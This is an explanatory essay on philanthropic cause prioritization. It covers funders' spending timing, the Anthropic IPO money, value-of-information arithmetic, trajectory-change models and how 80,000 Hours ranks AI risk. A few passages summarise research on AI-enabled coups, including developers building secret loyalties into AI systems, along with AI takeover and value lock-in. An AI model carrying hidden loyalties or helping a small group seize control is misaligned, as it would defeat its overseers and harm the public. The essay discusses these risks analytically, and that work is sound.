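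Coefficient still can't hire enough grantmakers. It planned to add about 70 staff across the organization in 2026, but some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. In May it estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and said that without the hire the money would usually sit unspent for another year. The value of the hire therefore comes from avoiding that delay. If waiting a year makes safety money 20% less useful, the hire is worth about $6 million in grants, which is still a lot for one person.

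A critic asked why money should go unspent. He said he could name five established groups that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who decide within a month or two. A Coefficient manager answered that some groups want other funders, some have grown since their last grant, some are waiting for a review, and others could use more money but not well enough to justify a grant. In the first three cases, smaller donors who already know an organization well have a good opportunity to give.

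### Giving now or later

A donor who waits can invest the money and learn more, but the best opportunities may be gone by then. If returns are logarithmic in each year's spending, a field does best with steady funding. A funder with $2 billion to spend over two years, in a field with no other money, should then spend $1 billion each year. If new donors are certain to bring $2 billion in the second year, the funder should spend everything in the first, so that the field has $2 billion each year.

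| New money in year 2 | Best spending in year 1 |
|---|---|
| None | $1 billion |
| 50% chance of $2 billion, otherwise none | $1.22 billion |
| $1 billion for certain | $1.5 billion |
| 90% chance of $2 billion, otherwise none | $1.6 billion |
| $2 billion for certain | $2 billion |

Coefficient Giving's decision to speed up its health giving in 2026 rests mainly on this reasoning. Coefficient's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the expected funding as the product of three very uncertain numbers: the value of some volatile assets, the share that will soon go to philanthropy, and the share of that going to global health and wellbeing. If each turns out to be half of what Coefficient expects, only an eighth of the money will arrive.

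Coefficient thinks the funding is as likely to be much larger than expected as it is to be low or zero, but that doesn't justify planning as if the average were certain. In the table, a 50% chance of $2 billion has the same expected value as a certain $1 billion, but it justifies less early spending because a year with very little funding does so much damage.

The table leaves out Coefficient's other reason, which is to give charities time to grow. Its new Launchpad Funds program offers $200,000 to $10 million to develop a fund for a neglected health or wellbeing problem, and $10 million to over $50 million to funds that are ready to operate at scale. Each problem has one manager responsible for solving it, and Coefficient favors funds that could later absorb at least $100 million from other donors. This spending is worth much less if those donors never contribute.

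Shorter AI timelines favor spending faster on AI safety. If there is a 20% chance each year that it becomes too late for the work to help, a dollar saved for three years has only a 51% chance of still being useful, so it would have to almost double in value to be worth holding. The same risk makes slow projects less valuable, since a training program that takes five years to produce results has a 33% chance of producing them in time.

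Coefficient thinks AI could reduce the need for aid if it is managed safely, so shorter timelines also favor spending a fixed health budget sooner. If AI causes a catastrophe instead, money saved for later health programs may never help anyone. The case for spending sooner is weaker if the wealth from AI doesn't reach the poorest people, who would still need aid. Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the health work, disagree about how soon transformative AI will come.

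### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, and the shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money. The table values them at the $83 offer price.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable for giving it away |
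| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's match | $66 billion | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days, and donor-advised funds have no yearly payout requirement |
| 80% of the seven founders' shares | $112 billion | The pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders can't sell some shares for up to a year |

The first two add up to about $136 billion. They were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share on the first day of trading and $144 billion at the close on 23 November. Within three sessions, the estimate fell by $12 billion, more than ten times what Coefficient gave in total in 2025.

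Anthropic's founders haven't chosen recipients, so nobody knows how much will go to AI safety or global health. The company's early commitments include $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. It has also given $40 million this year to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

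Charities have to decide how much to prepare for money that may go elsewhere. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the cash charity GiveDirectly has raised investment for a supply chain that can provide many more of the $15 phones its recipients need to receive payments. This is fairly safe because GiveDirectly already uses such phones. Hiring hundreds of permanent staff in expectation of a founder's gift would be much riskier.

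## How much should be spent on looking for better causes, and what has the search found?

A donor who expects to give for years can spend part of the money on finding out where the rest should go. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. Suppose cause A produces 10 units of good per dollar. Cause B has a 20% chance of producing 40 and otherwise produces nothing, so its expected value is 8. Without research, the donor picks A and gets 10. If research could reveal the truth about B, the donor would give to B when it works and to A when it doesn't, for an expected

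0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16.

The research is therefore worth up to 6 units for every dollar spent afterwards. A donor with $10 million could spend up to $3.75 million on it without doing less good overall, because the remaining $6.25 million at 16 units per dollar would produce the same 100 million units as $10 million at 10 units per dollar.

Real research is sometimes wrong. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of being right about B, whether or not B works. It will favor B 32% of the time, and half of those results will be correct. After a favorable result, B is therefore worth an expected 20 units per dollar, and the donor should switch to it. The expected value with the study is 0.32 × 20 + 0.68 × 10 = 13.2 units per dollar, which is 3.2 more than without it. A study that is right 57% of the time or less is worth nothing, because even after a favorable result, B would look no better than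 A.

A study costs the same whatever the size of the donor's budget, so donors with more to give gain more from it. If a perfect study costs $500,000, a donor with $1 million would produce 8 million units with the remaining $500,000, fewer than the 10 million from giving everything to A. A donor with $100 million would gain about 31% even from the study that is right 80% of the time. Small donors should therefore mostly use published research.

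Deadlines reduce the value further if the donor has to hold the money until the results arrive. The table uses the 20% annual chance that it becomes too late for AI safety work to help, and applies it to both causes.

| How often the study is right | Gain per dollar, no delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 6.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 0.6 | −1.6 |
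| 60% | 0.4 | −1.7 | −3.3 |

A donor can avoid most of this loss by continuing to fund A during the study. The research then guides only the money left when the study ends.

### Learning by making grants

Sometimes the only way to learn about a cause is to fund it. *Exploring* means trying options whose value is uncertain, and *exploiting* means using the best option already known. Suppose a donor with $20 million gives $1 million to B as a test. In expectation, that $1 million does 2 million fewer units of good than it would if given to A, because B's expected value is 2 units per dollar lower. If the test shows that B works, each of the remaining 19 million dollars does 30 more units of good. That possibility adds 114 million units in expectation. A donor with less than about $330,000 left to give after the test should skip it. Exploring is therefore most valuable early on, when many decisions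 are still to come.

The example assumes that the test shows whether B works. A test grant for AI safety would rarely show that, so a funder learns much less from exploring there.

### How funders narrow the list

Funders usually investigate in stages to avoid spending much on weak candidates. According to Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and Good Ventures planned to give each "shallow" investigation about 20 hours and each deeper one about three months. *Strategic Cause Selection* describes Coefficient Giving's current version of this process. In a shallow investigation, staff interview experts and read background material to learn what the problem is, what anyone could do about it and who is already working on it. A medium-depth investigation adds a full literature review, a possible strategy and sometimes exploratory grants. If staff find enough opportunities above the funding bar, Coefficient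 starts a fund and commits money for several years. It will delay entering a field if it can't find the right person to lead the work.

Coefficient now gives more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability when it judges candidate causes, because a problem that looks hopeless in the second year may look manageable by the fifth. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, adds that many causes are hard to tell apart on tractability because they fall in a vague middle range. One of her shortcuts is to compare spending with the size of the problem. Philanthropists spent about 45 cents on lead poisoning for each year of healthy life lost to it, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria or tuberculosis. This gave Coefficient a reason to look into lead poisoning, though it doesn't show that more money would help.

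There was also evidence that lead exposure was tractable. After researchers and officials in Bangladesh acted against sellers who brightened turmeric with lead, the share of contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. Coefficient launched a fund to reduce lead exposure in 2024 that spent $42 million in its first year, more than tripling the previous rate of philanthropic spending on the problem.

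Little is public about how many causes pass each stage. In an early count, Open Philanthropy listed ten published shallow investigations, one published medium-depth investigation and two more in progress. Coefficient says it has investigated hundreds of causes since 2012, and *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports 12 active programs. If "hundreds" means at least 200, at most about 6% of those causes led to a program active at that time.

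Charity Entrepreneurship chooses promising ideas for new charities and then recruits founders to carry them out. Its *Our Research Process 2023-2024* gives much better figures, but only for charity ideas within a cause.

| Stage | Ideas left at the end | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting ideas | 150–400 | 50 |
| Quick ratings | about 50 | 120 |
| Checks of evidence, risks and costs | about 15 | 130 |
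| Expert interviews and main objections | about 10 | 150 |
| Full investigation | 2–4 | 700–900 |

In Charity Entrepreneurship's quick ratings, two researchers each spend 2 to 12 minutes on an idea, and about three-quarters of the ideas go no further. In a round that ended in early 2023, it started with over 300 ideas and recommended four. It warned readers not to assume that a rejected idea has no merit, in part because some ideas scored low only because someone else was already starting them. Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026) credits the program with helping to start charities in fields from farm animal welfare to lead poisoning.

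Repeated screening also loses good ideas. If each of four stages keeps an excellent idea 80% of the time, the idea has a 41% chance of surviving all four. Unfamiliar ideas probably do worst in the quick ratings, where researchers have little besides first impressions to go on.

### The search for Cause X

William MacAskill used the name *Cause X* for an important moral catastrophe that nobody is yet addressing. In *Three Heuristics for Finding Cause X*, Vaughan (2016) expected such a cause to seem implausible or silly today and obvious later. The EA Forum entry *Cause X* gives two reasons to think one exists: people have only recently begun to compare causes systematically, and effective altruists have already changed their minds about which causes matter most. Neither reason shows how much better an undiscovered cause would be, or whether anyone could find it at a reasonable cost.

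One of three ways Vaughan suggested to look for causes is to ask whose interests people ignore, since moral concern has widened over the past few centuries. Farmed animals are one example. Oehlsen reports that American shelters raise about $431 for each animal they take in, while farm animal groups raise about a cent for each animal farmed. An early essay, *Finding more effective causes*, expressed doubt that searchers would find any more groups to add, but named "self-replicating code" as a possible exception. The welfare of AI systems has since become a small field of its own.

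Searchers can also follow a new technology and ask what it makes possible. Engineered pandemics and AI risk both became causes this way. The remaining method is to look for a *crucial consideration*, a fact or argument that would overturn a ranking. For example, a campaign to replace beef with chicken looks good if the only aim is to cut greenhouse gases. But it takes more than 100 chickens to replace the meat from one cow, so a donor who also cares about animals may conclude that the campaign does harm. Another overlooked consideration could reverse that conclusion, and searchers have no clear point at which to stop looking.

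### Three causes that grew out of AI

The philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed civil rights for robots in 1964, but the welfare of AI systems became a practical cause much later. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious or have morally important interests in the near future, and that companies should start preparing. Anthropic provided some of the first dedicated funding for the subject by supporting an early project behind that report, and hired a welfare researcher in 2024. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy and two partners invited proposals on AI sentience, and Anthropic gave some of its models the ability to end abusive conversations. The field is still tiny, and Todd says only a handful of people work on how to avoid treating AIs as mere tools without giving them rights that would let them dominate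 the world through sheer numbers.

Concern about AI-enabled concentration of power also builds on older work. Bryan Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) treated a lasting world dictatorship as a global catastrophic risk and considered how new technology might entrench it. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, offered up to $4 million for projects against AI-driven concentration of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, described the danger from AI in detail. A leader who could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would no longer need people's cooperation, and a developer could build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Todd now counts "only tens of people" working directly on concentration of power, although the experts in MIT's survey rated it among the five most severe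 AI risks.

Humans could gradually lose influence even if every AI system did what its users wanted, a risk known as *gradual disempowerment*. Paul Christiano described an early version in *What failure looks like* (2019), in which AI systems get better at pursuing easily measured goals and human reasoning slowly loses influence. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies treat people reasonably well partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could remove that need. Todd compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which typically treat their citizens worse than states that depend on income tax. No first grant stands out, since researchers at universities and existing AI organizations did much of the early work. Todd still regards gradual disempowerment as an emerging issue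 and knows of no convincing proposal to prevent it.

These causes score much higher on neglectedness because so few people work on them. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a field of 30 people scores 3 points more than AI alignment and control, which has roughly 1,000, and a field of five scores 4.6 points more. If importance and tractability were equal, an extra worker would be about 33 times as valuable in the field of 30 as in alignment and control, and about 200 times as valuable in the field of five. Nobody can confidently assume they are equal without a convincing proposal for preventing gradual disempowerment. The scores support paying a few capable people to look for proposals, which would also be a cheap way to find out whether the field could use more people.

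### Does the search reach far enough?

These three causes came mainly from people already studying AI rather than from a funder's broad survey of the world's problems. AI specialists were probably the best placed to notice them, but we don't know what specialists in other fields would have noticed. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review article, philanthropists search where their existing programs make it easiest to look.

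Funders can also look for new causes by asking other people for ideas through open calls. In 2022 Open Philanthropy invited essays on possible new causes and gave prizes to more than 150 entrants, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. The winning entries that Open Philanthropy listed covered pesticides and other neurotoxicants, violence against women and girls, sickle cell disease, and shareholder activism. By early 2024 it was supporting work on pesticide suicide and sickle cell disease, though the contest may not have been what identified these causes. Berger says Open Philanthropy had already made grants on pesticide suicide before launching the program that now covers it.

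Lead poisoning and sickle cell disease have little to do with AI, so the searchers are looking beyond their favorite subject. But both causes are easy to compare by deaths, healthy years and income. Oehlsen accepts that the funder's framework may favor marginal improvements over possible transformative ones, and could overlook basic science whose uses nobody can yet foresee. The search seems better at finding new problems that suit existing methods than causes that would require new ones.

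The search for better causes has also lost some of its researchers. The Global Priorities Institute closed in 2025, the same year 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI. Coefficient's cause prioritization team for catastrophic risks closed in mid-2025. Its former head, replying to an EA Forum user named Ozzie, explained that the program teams had more expertise and better contacts, and that their own team had mostly ended up helping with the program teams' projects. The reply didn't mention short AI timelines. Coefficient's separate worldview team also closed after its members left for other jobs, so little dedicated research capacity remained on the catastrophic-risk side.

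The search continues in global health. *Day in the Life* (Mousa, 2026) describes a portfolio of grants outside Coefficient's existing programs, meant to develop new ones. Current areas of interest include education in poorer countries, uses of AI to improve health and incomes, eye care, and migration.

*The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* summarizes Christiano's argument for more of this research, which is that some causes do far more good than others and people shouldn't yet be confident that they have found the best. *Global priorities research*, an undated 80,000 Hours profile, puts spending on such research at less than 0.01% of the $500 billion a year that goes to improving the world, or under $50 million. This low spending suggests that useful studies remain undone, but it doesn't show that every further study would be good value. Many would confirm what donors already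 do, and others would cover causes that no funder is willing to support.

Short timelines are a reason to stop slow research that holds up spending, but a much weaker reason to skip a three-month investigation. If there is a 20% chance each year that help comes too late, waiting three months reduces the value of the money by about 5%, so the study that is right 80% of the time still adds about 2.5 units per dollar. It is unclear whether any study of AI would be right that often. In a few weeks, an investigator can count the people working on AI welfare, but can't check whether a system is conscious or whether a policy would keep people in control. A funder with a large AI budget can still justify paying for short studies of who would do the work and what they would try, while its existing grants continue.

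## Is it better to prevent extinction or to improve the future that follows?

Most models of AI risk treat the value of humanity's future as fixed and estimate how much a grant raises the chance of having one. A donor could also try to make that future better. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead pointed out that Bostrom's argument for reducing existential risk leaves this option open. Bostrom had argued that lasting effects matter enormously because the future is so large, but that doesn't show that preventing catastrophe is the best way to have a lasting effect.

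Beckstead called a shift in the course of history a *trajectory change* and contrasted it with speeding up development. Thomas Edison mainly sped up development, since someone else would have invented the light bulb later if he hadn't. The US Constitution is an example of a trajectory change, because a different group of men could easily have written a different one, and it has been hard to alter since.

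Beckstead counted preventing extinction as an extreme trajectory change. The term now usually means a lasting change in how good the future is that doesn't come from preventing extinction. This definition still overlaps with reducing existential risk. Preventing a permanent worldwide dictatorship would count as both, because such a dictatorship would destroy most of humanity's potential without killing everyone. *Past and future trajectory changes* removes the overlap by excluding changes that come from preventing any existential catastrophe.

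Bostrom replied to Beckstead that existential risk is a useful concept if futures tend to be either very good or very bad, but that donors need a more complicated calculation if many outcomes in between are about equally likely. Bostrom also suggested that civilizations that start out well enough might eventually approach the best possible course by themselves, in which case trajectory changes would add little.

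### Four ways to alter the curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord pictures a graph of humanity's value per year against time. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, with no discounting. He then considers four simple changes to the curve.

Suppose humanity lasts another million years, and a year is worth 1 unit now, 10 on average and 12 at the end. The whole future is then worth 10 million units.

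| Change | Effect on the curve | Example | Units added if the end date is fixed | Units added if the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Slides left | Everything happens a year earlier | 11 | −1 |
| Speed-up | Squeezes horizontally | Progress is 1% faster forever | 20,000 | −99,000 |
| Gain | Rises by a fixed amount | 0.01 units more every year | 10,000 | Timing doesn't change |
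| Enhancement | Stretches upwards in proportion | Every year is 1% better | 100,000 | Timing doesn't change |

Advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's level with a year at the final level, so it is worth about the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. If it also brings the end forward by a year, perhaps because people invent a fatal technology sooner, humanity only loses a year. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that we know too little about how progress affects extinction to assume that general progress is good in the long run. He suggests either learning more about this or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

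Ord models preventing extinction separately, as raising the chance that the curve happens at all. Like an enhancement, this multiplies the value of the entire future, so making every future year 1% better is worth exactly as much as raising the chance of survival by 1% of its current level, for instance from 80% to 80.8%. A one-year advancement is worth only about as much as a one-in-a-million rise in that chance.

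### Would it have happened anyway?

These sums hold only if the change is permanent and nobody would otherwise have made it later. Ord thinks many proposed improvements fail the second condition. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably brought progress forward without changing its long-run pace.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to include this in an estimate. *Significance* is the average value per year that a feature of the world adds during the extra time an action brings about. *Persistence* is how long the feature lasts in total, and *contingency* is the share of that time that depends on the action. Multiplying them gives the value added:

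significance × persistence × contingency.

Suppose a campaign wins legal protection for conscious AI systems, worth 5 units a year for 1,000 years. If governments would have passed the same law ten years later without the campaign, contingency is 1% and the campaign adds 5 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 50 units. If the opposite law would have become permanent without the campaign, contingency is 100% and the campaign adds 5,000 units. The formula most naturally fits actions like this one, which change how long something lasts. MacAskill and colleagues also give a version in which contingency is the share of the feature's total value that depends on the action. That version also covers actions that make something better without making it last longer.

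In the ITN framework, the result helps estimate importance. An analyst adds up the products for every feature that progress on a problem would affect, then estimates tractability and neglectedness as before.

### Survival times quality

Forethought's 2025 series on "better futures" argues that longtermists have focused too much on survival. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) sets out the series' model, which multiplies the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century by the expected quality of the future if we avoid it. Quality is a percentage of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve.

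In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) illustrates the model with an 80% chance of survival and a future that is 10% as good as it could be, figures he says are close to his own view. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Raising survival to 90% increases it to 0.09, while raising quality to 20% increases it to 0.16, a gain eight times as large.

That comparison assumes that raising quality by 10 percentage points is as hard as raising survival by 10 points, and it may not be. A 10-point increase doubles the starting figure for quality but raises the one for survival by only an eighth. If equal proportional increases take the same effort, the two kinds of work are equally good, as in Ord's comparison.

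| Chance of survival | Quality if we survive | Value of one point of quality ÷ one point of survival | Value of perfect quality ÷ certain survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 4 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.25 |

MacAskill emphasizes the last column, which compares solving each problem completely. No donor can do that, so the third column is more useful. With his figures, a dollar is better spent on quality if it would raise quality by at least one-eighth as many points as it would raise survival.

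He adds that a world that only just avoids catastrophe is likely to be badly coordinated, so its future will probably be worse than average. If the futures that safety work saves are only 5% as good as they could be, the gain from raising the chance of survival to 90% falls by half, to 0.005.

The 10% figure also blurs the boundary between the two kinds of work. Ord says a future could count as an existential catastrophe only if it kept no more than roughly a tenth of its potential value. If MacAskill is right about quality, the average surviving future is already close to that threshold. In his model, "survival" means avoiding a future worth almost nothing, so work on survival includes preventing a permanent AI takeover as well as extinction.

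### How hard is a near-best future to reach?

The case for improving the future is much weaker if societies that survive tend to do well anyway. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a pleasant future in which 100 billion people live happily and freely, war has ended and animals suffer very little. They argue that even this world could fail to achieve most of the possible value. It might mistreat digital minds, or give the resources of other star systems to whoever arrives first. It might also be too small, because on the total view of population ethics, a perfect society that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible.

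They also offer a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as freedom, happiness and diversity. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is about 7% as good as the best one in a thousand. If we average the factors instead of multiplying them, the figure rises to about 58%. Multiplying makes sense if one serious flaw can ruin an otherwise good world, as chronic pain can ruin a good life. But many people would say that a free and happy society with too little diversity is still mostly good.

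Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of quality provides another test. A future is 10% as good as the best if it is equal in value to a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who would refuse to swap the ordinary future for that gamble, even after setting aside the deaths of people now alive, should use a figure above 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, but reply that moral views on which most good futures are nearly equal are hard to construct without other implausible features.

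A very good future may be a narrow target, but that is less of a problem if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether better reflection, perhaps with superintelligent advisers, would lead people to the same moral view. It argues that this is doubtful because people today mostly agree on things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Once technology can easily provide those, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values achievement may want very different worlds.

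Trade between groups is more promising. If most people care little about digital minds and a minority cares a lot, the minority can pay the majority to treat digital minds well. This works less well between groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes. It also requires several groups to have power, so a dictatorship would prevent it. After weighing these arguments, Forethought puts the expected quality of the future at 5% to 10%. MacAskill had earlier put it below 1%. At that level, a percentage point of quality would be worth at least 80 percentage points of survival, compared with 8 to 16 under Forethought's estimate. The estimate changed this much on argument alone, so it can't support a precise ranking.

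A world that achieves only a tiny percentage of what is possible could still be far better than ours, as one participant noted in a reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*.

### Would an improvement last?

Extinction is permanent, but improvements to the future may not last, because later generations can reverse a law or abandon a moral belief. If raising the future's quality from 10% to 20% has only a 12.5% chance of lasting, and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected gain falls from 0.08 to 0.01, the same as the gain from raising the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. Later catastrophes don't affect this comparison much, because they would end the future whether it had been improved or saved from extinction.

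The main reason to think changes made now will last is *value lock-in*, in which a society's guiding values become fixed for a very long time. Past regimes changed partly because rulers died, officials disobeyed or rival states overtook them. A government that relied on AI systems might avoid all three. The systems wouldn't age, and their owner could copy them exactly and check that each copy still had the original goals. Forethought also expects superintelligence to make unbreakable agreements possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if AI causes an industrial explosion, people could begin settling other star systems within years or decades, and the first claims would cover nearly all the resources anyone will ever have.

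Lock-in isn't inevitable. Whoever attempted it would need AI systems that reliably kept their goals for thousands of years, and enough power to stop everyone else from undoing it. If several countries have advanced AI, they may keep changing each other's plans. But a donor doesn't need to think lock-in is likely, because even a 1-in-8 chance that an improvement lasts is enough in the example above.

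Lock-in also makes mistakes permanent. A society that fixed its values in 1800 might have kept slavery. It is therefore safer to work on delaying irreversible decisions and keeping power divided than on making today's preferred values permanent.

### Who decides what is better?

Most people want to avoid being killed, whatever their politics or religion, but they agree much less about what a good future looks like. Settling the galaxy could look like a triumph to someone who thinks more happy lives make the world better, and a disaster to an environmentalist who wants other planets left alone. Giving votes to digital minds could be just as divisive. A philanthropist who funds one side of these disputes is trying to settle them on behalf of people who never authorized it.

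MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls *viatopia*, a state from which society can find its own way to a near-best future. He suggests that in this state existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many options would stay open, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. This is a more modest goal than designing a utopia, and people with very different values could support much of it. But the choice of procedure for making those decisions isn't neutral. Majority rule could ban something that a minority values above everything else, while bargaining favors whoever starts with the most resources.

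Disagreement is sharpest over suffering. On *suffering-focused* views, preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. If 99% of a future's resources produce happiness, 1% produce suffering, and suffering counts 100 times as much, that future is worse than extinction. Its quality is therefore negative in the survival-times-quality model. If quality is −5%, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 90% lowers the expected value from −0.04 to −0.045, so work to prevent extinction does harm. Raising quality by 10 percentage points to 5%, with survival still at 80%, increases the expected value to 0.04.

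MacAskill accepts that preventing astronomical amounts of suffering might be the top priority under some values, though his series focuses on making good futures better. Forethought discusses the danger of extortion, in which a group threatens to create suffering because its opponents care about preventing it. Even a few such threats, if carried out, could outweigh a great deal of good. Suffering-focused donors may still support some AI safety work, since an AI that took over could spread suffering through space even without humans. They have less reason to fund pandemic shelters, which mainly keep humanity alive.

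### What this changes for AI funding

MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection to his own case, and claims only that work on quality is roughly as high a priority as work on survival. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* also calls the tractability of this work unclear. By 80,000 Hours' estimates, an additional $15 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the chance of survival is 80% and the expected quality of the future is 10%, the same money would have to raise quality by 0.0125 percentage points to do as much good. The required increase is small, but nobody can measure a change in the expected quality of the entire future, whereas safety researchers can at least run experiments on current models.

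MacAskill also argues that work on improving the future is more neglected than work on preventing extinction, because people care more about their own safety than about the distant future. This is plausible for rules about digital minds or space, but less clear for values in general, since political parties, religious groups and rights campaigns already spend heavily on shaping what later generations believe.

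The two aims favor different AI projects. Research that makes AI obey its developer helps prevent an AI takeover, but it could also help that developer seize power. A donor concerned with the quality of the future would therefore focus more on who controls the system and what values it has. MacAskill suggests, among other things, reducing the risk that a small group takes control, giving AI systems good and reflective values as well as making them accept correction, and preparing rules for space and for the rights of digital beings.

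Preventing a takeover by a small group is the easiest of these to support, because a permanent dictatorship would count as a catastrophe on the usual definition and would also harm people alive today. The case for space governance depends much more on longtermism, because rules about other galaxies would do very little for the present generation.

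## How did AI risk reach the top of career rankings, and were the rankings steered?

Career advisers adjust cause rankings for the job and the person, because a doctor who has trained for ten years can't switch to AI safety in an afternoon the way a malaria donor can. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk first since 2016 and has concentrated on it since 2025. Critics say the community behind that ranking was always likely to put AI risk first.

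### From a pressing problem to a good job

The good a person does in a job is roughly the marginal value of work on the problem, multiplied by the role's leverage and the person's fit for it. *Leverage* is how much money, labor or policy the role lets someone direct. A grantmaker who directs $30 million a year has 1,000 times the leverage of a donor who gives $30,000, but the grantmaker's own contribution is only the improvement over what a colleague in the same job would have funded.

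The 80,000 Hours rubric adds 4 points for an exceptional fit, 2 for a reasonable fit and none for a bad fit, with every two points representing a factor of ten. Suppose AI risk scores 26 for an extra worker and factory farming scores 22, the middle of the range that 80,000 Hours' earlier estimates imply.

| Person | AI risk, including fit | Factory farming, including fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable fit for both | 28 | 24 |
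| Exceptional fit for farm animal work, reasonable fit for AI | 28 | 26 |
| Exceptional fit for farm animal work, bad fit for AI | 26 | 26 |

An exceptional fit for the less pressing problem therefore outweighs a reasonable fit for the more pressing one only if their scores are less than two points apart. If factory farming scored 24, the person in the middle row would do equal good working on either problem, and the person in the bottom row would do ten times as much good working on factory farming.

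The lowest score on the fit scale seems too high. 80,000 Hours writes that people who find a field totally demotivating will have almost no impact in it, but a score of 0 makes them a tenth as useful as a reasonable recruit. On its 2016 list, AI scored over six points higher than health in developing countries, so by these scores even a brilliant malaria researcher with no aptitude for AI should have switched, which 80,000 Hours doesn't advise. Todd writes that an amazing opportunity on a second-tier problem is better than a mediocre one on a top problem, and that a great economist should look for ways to apply economics instead of retraining as a biologist.

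Fit also matters more in some jobs than in others. A great researcher achieves far more than an average one, while one donor's money is as useful as another's. 80,000 Hours suggests that people estimate their percentile in a field and adjust for how much performance varies there. If the top 2% achieve at least ten times as much as the median, and impact follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, someone better than 84% of the field achieves about three times as much as the median. People tend to underestimate how interested they could become in a new subject, so their early guesses about fit in unfamiliar fields are often too low.

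*Career capital* is the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that make someone more useful later. Suppose a graduate can either do 1 unit of good a year for ten years, or study for two years and then do 1.5 units a year for eight. Studying first does more good in total, 12 units compared with 10. But if each year brings a 20% chance that all later work will come too late to help, the expected total is about 4.0 units for studying first and 4.5 for starting immediately. Short AI timelines therefore favor starting work early.

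*Replaceability* is the extent to which someone else would do the work anyway. Suppose an applicant would do 100 units of good in a job, and the runner-up would do 80 units there or 50 elsewhere. If the applicant accepts, together they do 150 units. If the applicant declines, the total is 80 plus whatever the applicant does elsewhere. So the applicant should accept only if their best alternative is worth less than 70 units.

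When people coordinate, they may do more good in total if the best person for one job takes another. Suppose Ana would do 10 units of good in AI safety or 9 in pandemic prevention, while Ben would do 8 in AI safety or 3 in pandemic prevention. Ana is better at both, but together they do 17 units if she takes the pandemic job and only 13 if she takes the AI job. Ana's *comparative advantage* is in pandemic prevention. A cause ranking can't show this, because comparative advantage depends on who else is available.

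### Global health first, then AI

According to 80,000 Hours' *The world's biggest problems*, part of an older career guide, staff first thought the most urgent problems were diseases in the poorest countries, but by 2016 they had put AI first. Todd says they had followed AI well before then. In 2016, however, a neural network mastered the board game Go much faster than expected, and many researchers began to predict human-level AI within their lifetimes.

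80,000 Hours no longer produces the ranking by adding up scores. Arden, then its website director, explained on the EA Forum that staff had stopped publishing numbers because they didn't base their views on the estimates, which also made the list look more precise than it was. Arden started from the previous list, collected opinions from staff and outside advisers, and then decided how to combine them without a vote. 80,000 Hours had two research staff at the time and didn't publish its surveys of advisers.

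One forum user noticed that all six advisers named on the website had close ties to effective altruism and longtermism. Arden replied that many others went unnamed, and that the main difficulty was finding credible experts who would give their time. People who shared the organization's values tended to be more eager to help. Arden also said that importance, tractability and neglectedness substantially drove the list. That may well be true, but readers can't recalculate the ranking or see how much changing one input would affect it.

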